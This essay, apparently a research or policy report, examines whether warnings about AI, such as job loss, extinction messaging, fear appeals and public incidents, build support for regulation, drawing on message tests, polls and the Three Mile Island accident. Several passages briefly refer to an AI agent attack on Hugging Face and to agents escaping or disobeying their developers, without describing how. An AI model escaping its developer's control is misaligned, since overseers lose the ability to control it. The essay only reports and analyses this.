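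The two dangers also share a cause. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most human work, and the same systems might be hard to control. Limiting their development would address both dangers, much as ending CFC production reduced both the risk of skin cancer and the damage to the ozone layer. Senator Bernie Sanders has made the connection in practice. In October 2025 his committee staff warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and in December he called for a national halt to building data centres.

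The staff report, however, proposed a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots, which would share out the gains from automation without making AI systems safer. Senator Josh Hawley also addressed the two problems separately. In autumn 2025 he sponsored one bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI and another to have the government test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control.

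Others answer that job loss is a signal of a different danger. AI could put millions of people out of work and remain under human control, or help someone start a pandemic while employment was high. A worker with a generous pension or a guaranteed job would have less reason to oppose AI development, however dangerous it became. Concern about jobs can also lead people to support building more AI infrastructure. Among Americans who told Quinnipiac they would support an AI data centre in their community, 77 percent gave job creation as a reason. Construction workers and factory towns would stand to lose from a pause.

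The evidence so far fits the sceptics' view better. Job worries make AI a political subject and probably make voters more willing to accept regulation, but supporters of limits on frontier AI still have to make the case for those limits separately. If they rest that case on jobs, and remote work turns out to explain most of the gap among young workers, opponents could treat the warnings about AI as discredited, even though the danger of losing control does not depend on graduate hiring.

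### How job loss scores on the six tests

Job loss can be measured well. Payroll records cover millions of people, and the Stanford team has begun publishing its main results every month, so researchers can follow changes almost as they happen. It is much harder to establish the cause. Economists still disagree about whether AI accounts for most of the gap among young workers or almost none of it. Individual applicants know even less, because employers rarely tell those they reject whether they hired someone older, hired nobody or bought software.

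The visible part of the threat is mostly imagined. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota quoted by Fortune, says his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own, and he pictures "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. His fear is as vivid and personal as anything people said about ultraviolet light. But the effect researchers have measured can't be photographed, because it consists of jobs that were never advertised or filled.

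Job loss feels like a personal threat more than any other candidate does, though about seven in ten workers are still not worried about their own jobs. People who feared skin cancer from ozone loss could also wear a hat or stop buying spray cans, whereas Theusch said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

Job loss is weak evidence of catastrophic danger from AI. If AI systems could do nearly all the work of software engineers and scientists, they would also have many of the abilities that make loss of control possible. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so employment could look healthy until after a single laboratory had built a dangerous system. A sudden wave of layoffs could also come from a recession or from managers who overestimated what AI could do, and would then be little evidence of how dangerous the systems were.

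## Do vivid warnings build support for action on AI?

Campaigners who want limits on the most capable AI systems have to choose between warning about extinction, the danger they most want to prevent, and warning about harms that people already fear, such as losing a job. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments on which warnings work. Hearing about extinction seems to make people more worried about it, especially if the subject is new to them. But extinction ranked last as a reason to act in two tests that compared it with other harms from AI.

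### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk (here, the danger that AI wipes out humanity). Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling.

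Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one wording to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about extinction came last. The paper's abstract says that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

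Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four appear to take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail. However, Seismic had already published a report on how AI affects things people care about in daily life, and the new results supported that approach.

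### What a forced ranking measures

The method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message "very convincing". A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times and was picked as most compelling 300 times and least compelling 200 times would score plus 10 percent. In this survey each message appeared about 3,500 times, so large differences between themes are unlikely to be due to chance.

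But every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all of them work. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade 25. Extinction would lose, just as it would if it persuaded nobody. The ranking records which messages people prefer, but it cannot show whether any message changed a belief or led to an action.

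People also misjudge what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate protest group, that showed different adverts for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. People said they preferred polite invitations, but urgent instructions and pictures of floods worked better. The focus groups in the American study are a similar reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

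Each theme had only three messages, so the results also depend on how each one was worded. One mental health message, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without that message, the average was about zero.

A British trial avoided some of these problems. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, described its plan in a funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. It would have different groups read about different harms, then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. The trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467 participants. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14,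 the lowest of all.

An index score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction messages had no effect, just as ranking last wouldn't. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial measured actions as well as opinions. Messages about jobs came first in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain. The two studies had similar results for extinction despite using different methods in different countries, which makes it less likely that the American result came from three badly written messages.

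### Death, growth and the self

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. First, people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people so anxious that they cling to their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever disturbed them. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention and then make them reject the message. Second, people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which may make scenarios of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. Third, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect), but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest reference points most people have are films about killer robots.

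The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other fields and had no direct experimental evidence about AI. Mortality avoidance fits their results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, and focus groups discussing children kept bringing up the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, even though both subjects involve death. The theory is also in some doubt, because a project that repeated one of its classic experiments in about 20 laboratories failed to find the effect, although defenders of the theory dispute the analysis.

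Self-reference explains more. Most people have a job or depend on somebody who does, and parents can easily imagine losing a child. The personal connection can be indirect. People aged 65 and over, many of them retired, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, perhaps because they were thinking of their families. But the classic experiments on self-reference tested memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it.

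Nuclear war is an obvious objection, because it also threatened mass death that few people had experienced, yet it produced large protest movements. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was never so remote. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many who watched *The Day After* in 1983 remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that people cannot engage with extinction at all, because it suggests that they can if something in their experience resembles it.

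### The theme or the missing events

When Americans ranked the messages in October 2025, the most successful themes were connected to real events. The Raine family had sued OpenAI in August, and the first version of the Stanford study of young workers had appeared that year. People had warned of extinction in open letters and speeches, but it may have come last because nothing had happened yet to make it seem real.

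Google search data in the same paper gives this explanation some support. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when experts published their one-sentence statement, but the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of each of three deaths. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until coverage of Adam Raine's death. The researchers warn that search figures are volatile, and a search doesn't show what the searcher thinks.

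By September 2026 there had been events, most obviously the attack on Hugging Face, and majorities in two polls saw AI as a possible threat to human survival. The 2025 ranking may therefore seem out of date.

The polls don't establish that vivid warnings build support for action, because the public was already worried when the message about extinction came last. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in several polls up to 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI. Someone can agree that extinction would be terrible and still find a message about jobs more compelling. Even after the summer's incidents, about twice as many people in the ABC News poll of October 2026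 saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction.

News of events can raise an issue's salience, at least briefly. In a British experiment described in Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, 2,573 people each read one of 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests, while 649 others read nothing. Issue salience was higher among the readers, but they had just read about the environment, and the experiment could not show how long the difference lasted.

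Both explanations are probably partly right. People who warn about extinction can now cite events, but extinction is probably still a less persuasive reason to act than jobs. Both tests took place before the agent attack, so the obvious next step is to repeat them with the same wording.

### Tests that look for a change of mind

Other experiments have tested whether a warning changes people's views, which a ranking cannot show. In the largest, three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of present harms, or a benefit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that the headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. A headline is a very mild treatment, so this is good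 evidence that the subject can affect people who have not sought it out. Participants were still more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

An hour of argument had a larger effect on a much less typical audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed counterarguments raised by the host, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The change depended heavily on how much respondents already knew.

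| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers had heard fewer of the arguments. But the expert row reflects two people changing their minds, and the study had no control group. Soares is one of its two authors. Another 40 people answered only the pre-event survey. If some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the true average rise was smaller.

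*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a randomised test in which AI experts each read one of four texts: a summary of the case for worry by Stuart Russell, an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on concern. The study surveyed only 111 experts, fewer than 30 for each text, so it could have detected only a large effect. Still, people who work on AI have usually decided what they think, and a short reading seems unlikely to change their views.

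A warning can be vivid without describing a real event. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a test of several stories about harm from AI, most of them real news reports. The most compelling was an invented one about an identifiable person who falls victim to a nerve agent designed by an AI system. This complicates the advice to talk about jobs and children instead of catastrophe, because a chemical weapon is closer to the catastrophic dangers of misuse than a layoff is. The story was compelling because it had a victim readers could picture. Loss of control is harder to present this way. The Hugging Face attack now provides a true story, but it has no victim most people would recognise.

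### Frightening people and telling them what to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. The most thorough review is *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, who combined 127 papers with a total of 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward the campaign's aim by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect. Someone who saw such a message would end up closer to that aim than someone who did not about 58 percent of the time. The team found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, which is evidence against the idea that alarming people makes them reject the message.

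Fear had more effect when the message told people that they could do something about the threat, when it presented the threat as severe and likely to affect them, and when it asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, instead of a lasting change of habit, such as giving up smoking.

The psychologist Kim Witte had proposed an explanation in the 1990s. People who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they judge whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can try to reduce the danger, while those who feel helpless try to reduce their fear, perhaps by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. A smaller and stricter review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) supports this more strongly than Tannenbaum's does, finding that threats changed behaviour only when people believed they could act. The reviews differ on whether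 fear alone does a little good or none, but both support telling people what to do.

People worried about the ozone layer could wear a hat or avoid spray cans, but people who fear extinction from AI have no similar way to act on their worry. Refusing to use a chatbot does not protect anyone from a system built in a laboratory. Fear seems to encourage one-time actions most, and signing a petition is one. But signing does not make the signer immediately safer, so the health findings may not fully apply to AI.

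Research on climate change, where individuals face the same difficulty, is mixed. In the Extinction Rebellion experiment, urgent instructions and alarming pictures worked better. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 31,324 Americans completed exercises based on 17 approaches, and positive messages did the most to encourage collective action. Both results could hold if fear makes people notice a problem and confidence that action will work persuades them to join in, but neither experiment tested that combination for AI.

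Opponents of data centres have a clearer task than people campaigning against the risk of human extinction from AI. Local residents can object to a specific building before their council votes on it. By 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres. PauseAI's largest protest to that point, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Residents also want to protect their water supply and keep their electricity bills down, so a clear target is only one reason for the difference.

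### How worried voters can get little policy

Most Americans say they are worried about AI and want rules for it. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 91 percent said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems. But support for a policy only puts pressure on politicians if some supporters will vote based on it.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters whose views on independent safety standards match the national figures in the same poll, with 86,000 in favour and 9,000 against. If one supporter in 200 would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who opposes the standards could lose 430 votes. If one opponent in 20 would switch, perhaps because a local employer objects to the rules, a candidate who supports them could lose 450. A candidate who looked only at votes would then have no reason to support the standards, even though 86% of constituents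 favour them.

US gun policy is an example of this imbalance. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Four months later, the Senate still rejected an expansion of the checks. The shooting was vivid and support was broad, but the opponents were better organised and more likely to vote on the issue.

People seem to be less concerned about AI than about several other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In another survey, researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. They estimated that 9 percent named AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons. Both surveys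 may understate how much attention people pay to AI after the events of summer 2026.

When most voters aren't paying attention to an issue, officials, companies and organised groups have more say over it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this idea in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using almost 1,800 policy questions. After accounting for the views of wealthy people and interest groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans want the same thing on most questions, so it is hard to separate their influence. The AI industry has the resources to benefit when voters aren't paying attention, and one political committee funded largely by people in the industry had $125 million to spend.

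Worried voters also don't agree on what they want. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered people four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's September figures by 2024 vote. Among voters on the right, 61 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but 44 percent wanted a pause in development and 40 percent wanted it to continue. Senator Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence that month, and President Trump rejected the idea. A politician who hears that voters are frightened could reasonably support a ban, a slowdown or an inspection regime, or wait to see which becomes popular.

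Trippenbach and colleagues propose to get around low salience by mobilising people over jobs and children, then using that pressure to win measures that also apply to catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Environmental policy offers a rough precedent, because air quality, wildlife and energy security began as separate concerns and became one political cause. The researchers admit that the plan could stall at age limits for chatbots, which is close to what happened after the teenagers' deaths. An audit requirement would apply to more dangerous systems only if it were written to cover them, and parents who had already won protection for their children would have little reason to keep campaigning for that.

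## Can vivid signals misdirect policy or provoke a backlash?

People often ignore warnings about AI, or agree with them but vote based on other issues. Warnings that do get attention can cause harm. People may misunderstand the danger, neglect other problems or support an expensive overreaction. Opponents may dismiss the warning as a trick, and rivals may conclude that the technology is worth having. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some of the best-known examples are weaker than they seem.

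### Learning the wrong lesson

The ozone hole left many people with the false belief that it causes climate change. Pablo Meira Cartea, a professor of environmental education, claims in Mètode that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause, but the surveys he cites give lower figures. The share who thought it true that climate change is "a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer" rose from 59 percent in 2000 to 71 percent in 2013. Several organisations ran these surveys, so part of the rise may come from differences in method. Some people also agree with any plausible statement an interviewer reads out, so fewer would probably have named the hole unprompted.

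Even so, the mistake of blaming global warming on the ozone hole was common, and Meira Cartea reports that researchers have found it in every society they have studied. The ozone hole became famous about a decade before climate change did, and he argues that people save effort by basing their idea of a new problem on an old one. They already pictured gases damaging the sky and sunlight pouring through the gap, which seemed to explain why the planet was warming. Many Spaniards also thought that cancer was the main health threat from climate change.

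It is less clear that the confusion did much harm. Meira Cartea thinks it seems to have little effect on whether people respond to climate change, since someone who blames the wrong gas may still want less pollution. The error matters more when people choose a remedy. Someone who thinks spray cans cause global warming could reasonably conclude that manufacturers solved the problem by removing CFCs. Policymakers, too, can focus on one problem and neglect another. Companies adopted some CFC substitutes because they spare the ozone layer, but these are also greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to phase them down only in 2016.

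People who blamed an AI attack for the outages of November 2026 may have learned a similar wrong lesson. They became more afraid of AI because of failures that mostly had other causes. Replacing old computer systems might prevent more outages, but it would not stop an agent from escaping its developer's control.

### A limited supply of worry

Other critics accept that extinction warnings are memorable but object that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

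The theory behind this objection is the "finite pool of worry", which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to environmental concern in the 1990s. According to the theory, people have a limited capacity for concern, so when one threat becomes more pressing they worry less about the others. The best evidence for it comes from the recession after 2008, when concern about climate change seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States.

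The pandemic was a harder test, because it gave people so much else to worry about. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. During a strict lockdown, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent chose Covid-19.

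Attention did shift. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes a study of several countries that found the same pattern and proposed a finite pool of attention rather than of worry. In the paper's own 2023 survey of Ukraine, 52 percent said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 percent were worried about extreme weather in the next three years. The paper has no comparable figure from before the invasion, so worry about extreme weather could have been higher then.

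They also cite an experiment in which Europeans reminded of Covid-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. Crowding out may therefore affect what people want governments to do, even when it doesn't change how worried they are.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test for AI. The researchers ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except half of those in the second experiment, who were British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions on one theme, such as extinction, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

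The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the theory were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with those who saw none.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
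|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Size of the impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
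| Size of the impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the effects were real.

Only one of the seven results suggested distraction. It narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. The third experiment had no British participants, though, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

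This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't quickly make people indifferent to present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that concerns about AI usually reinforce each other. But reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

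The experiments also tested individuals, while the critics' stronger claim is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result leaves open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all of them to both problems. In autumn 2025, however, the California legislature passed one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks. That is one example from a large state, but it shows that this competition doesn't always prevent action on both.

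### Three Mile Island

The standard example of overreaction is the response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, pumps failed at about 4 a.m. on 28 March and the reactor shut itself down. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and partly melted.

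Very little radiation got out. The roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray and about what they got from natural sources every three or four days. Later studies detected no effect on anyone's physical health.

Public fear was far out of proportion to the radiation dose. Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. According to The Option Space, about 140,000 people left, far more than he had advised to. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

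Some of the fear came from a mistake by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to *Three Mile Island*, Walker's (2004) history of the accident, a hydrogen bubble had formed inside the reactor vessel, and the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried after a rough calculation that it might explode. Hydrogen needs oxygen to burn, but his staff mostly asked outside experts how fast oxygen would build up and how bad an explosion would be, not whether the vessel could contain any free oxygen. On the Saturday, Hendrie told reporters that an evacuation out to 20 miles might be necessary, which set off a burst of panic. By Sunday afternoon the experts had reconsidered whether free oxygen could be present and agreed that the bubble could not burn. Walker calls the episode "a stunning miscalculation" but thinks the agency was right to investigate.

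The accident also led to lasting improvements. The NRC revised operator training, required plants to report significant events immediately and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. In December 1979 the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance, putting managers under pressure from their peers. Operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. These reforms dealt with what had gone wrong, including the operators' inability to tell what their reactor was doing. The tiny dose is also a poor measure of how much reform was justified, because more radiation could have escaped from a reactor with a melting core that its operators only partly understood.

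The case for calling the response to Three Mile Island an overreaction rests on what happened to the nuclear industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, and regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that the United States would otherwise have about 200 more reactors. They used a method called synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to match the United States before 1979, then treats the later gap as the effect of the accident. They also found that between 1980 and 1984 companies cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident.

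Koomey and Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, think the accident mattered less than economics. About 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before 1979, and companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, but they had 35 percent more in 1975, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above until at least 1984. Interest rates then reached about 20 percent, which was ruinous for projects that take years to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

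Neither side can isolate the accident's effect. The 40 percent figure shows that the decline began earlier, but it doesn't explain the other 60 percent. The synthetic control estimate includes the effects of anything else that hurt American reactors more than foreign ones after 1979, such as the surplus of power plants. The 32 abandoned reactors are the best evidence for a large effect, because companies had already spent money on them. But a company with too many power plants and loans at 20 percent interest would have had reason to stop building anyway. The accident probably sped up a decline that was already under way, and it may have made recovery harder once borrowing became cheaper.

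Poberejsky and Gex also calculate that a larger nuclear industry would have prevented about 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution. That figure is very uncertain because it assumes much more powerful reactors supplying about 94 percent of the country's electricity. Still, restricting one technology can leave people relying on something more harmful but less frightening. The comparison with AI is limited, because Three Mile Island hit an industry that was already running out of customers. AI companies are expanding rapidly, so an accident of similar size would probably do less to stop them.

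### False alarms and lost trust

A warning that turns out to be wrong may also weaken the next one. After the bubble episode, industry experts told the NRC that it had failed at "sophomore-level nuclear engineering", and Thornburgh stayed angry with Hendrie. But local people came to admire Harold Denton, the NRC official in charge at the site, who refused to confirm the bubble had gone until better measurements convinced him. Some wore T-shirts thanking him by name. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the public can forgive a false alarm if somebody they trust corrects it openly.

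Research on weather warnings is mixed on whether false alarms weaken later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents who had been told to leave for a hurricane that then missed them, and found that the false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the next one.

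The release of GPT-2, an early language model, is a well-known candidate for a false alarm about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have often cited this as a sign that AI companies exaggerate, although a short delay was a precaution with little downside.

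Some warnings will look false even when they are accurate. Suppose an expert correctly says that each of ten new AI systems has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of them will, so the expert will probably seem to have been wrong ten times in a row. Stating the probability with the warning helps somewhat, but headlines and slogans usually leave it out.

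### Hoax, marketing and party politics

The most prominent rejection of AI warnings came from President Trump. IBTimes UK reports that in mid-September 2026 he spoke by phone to a technology conference in Los Angeles, after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," he said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He added that "we have to be careful", but that this didn't mean stopping an industry. He also called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

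The timing makes this look like a backlash, since an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning and calls for a slowdown were growing, but Trump also described AI as a source of wealth, which gave him a reason to oppose a slowdown regardless of the warnings. His administration still acted as though the danger might be real. Within two weeks he signed the voluntary White House accord with six technology companies, and by November his task force was discussing attacks by AI agents.

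Voters are less divided by party than this might suggest. Blaze Media compares how people who voted for the right and the left in 2024 answered Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September.

| Answer | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% |

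On the left, 72 percent saw at least a moderate risk, 11 points more than on the right. The gap was wider over what to do, with pausing leading continuing by 30 points on the left but only 4 on the right. Blaze Media suggests that part of this reflects the contrast between Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Trump's wish to lead the AI race. If so, the gap could grow as each party's supporters learn where its leaders stand. The ABC News poll a month later found a 16-point gap on the danger itself, but its question was about a "high risk" of extinction, so the two results do not show a trend.

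Other sceptics say the alarm is marketing. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and about a quarter of Politico's respondents suspected that this was why industry leaders issued warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a fuller version of this argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and this distracts people from the harm AI does now.

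The paper replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its release attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily stop anyone from addressing current harms. But it agrees with critics that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could distract from those harms. Although the paper appeared before the September 2026 accord, the same concern applies to that accord.

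OpenAI paused training and shelved a finished model that autumn, which would be an unusually expensive form of marketing. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. DuPont stood to profit from a ban on CFCs, which really were destroying the ozone layer. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing is a good reason to prefer evidence from people who do not sell AI, such as the METR and Redwood investigators, over statements by chief executives.

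### When a warning speeds up a race

Governments can respond to a warning about a powerful technology by trying to get it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built one, and the Allies later learned that the German effort had not come close. In a milder example from AI, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's leading Go player, in China in May 2017, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", although the government was already interested in AI and would probably have produced some kind of plan without them.

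A warning can make the danger clearer without changing what a government does. Suppose a government believes that an advanced AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe no matter who builds it, and that the first to build it will gain a large advantage. If the government expects its rival to build the system regardless, holding back would give up the advantage without reducing the risk. A vivid incident might raise the government's estimate to 20 percent, but its reasoning would change only if it believed that the rival was also alarmed and would stop too.

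Fear has sometimes led rivals to cooperate. The Option Space notes that within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests, and that wider arms agreements followed. Both governments had faced the same danger at the same time, and neither could escape it by building more weapons.

A signal's effect probably also depends on what it shows. AlphaGo showed a powerful system under its owner's control, so other countries wanted one too. They have less reason to want an AI system that disobeys its own developer. But after the Hugging Face attack, two senators called for stronger security standards and faster development of AI tools for defence. Such tools may be useful, since they can find software flaws before attackers do. The risk is that each attack becomes an argument for more capable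 systems while work on controlling them gets less money.

### Telling healthy alarm from distortion

Healthy alarm changes with the evidence. Officials, at least, stopped fearing the hydrogen bubble within about a day of experts asking the right question. Pollsters could test whether public alarm about an AI incident also responds to evidence by asking the same people about it before and after investigators publish an explanation. If people worry just as much whether the cause turns out to be a rogue agent or a faulty router, the incident is probably confirming what they already believed.

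Whether a remedy addresses the cause of an incident also matters. Better training for reactor operators addressed a cause of the accident at Three Mile Island. If an AI agent escaped, rules on isolating test systems and reporting incidents would address the cause, while a ban on chatbots in schools would not, whatever its other merits.

Surveys of worry are a weak test of whether one AI risk crowds out another, because attention and money can shift even when worry doesn't. A better test would compare the staff, budgets and laws that governments devote to present harms and to catastrophic risks before and after a scare. The best evidence of racing would be whether rival governments respond to an incident with inspections and shared information, or with larger budgets for building the same systems.

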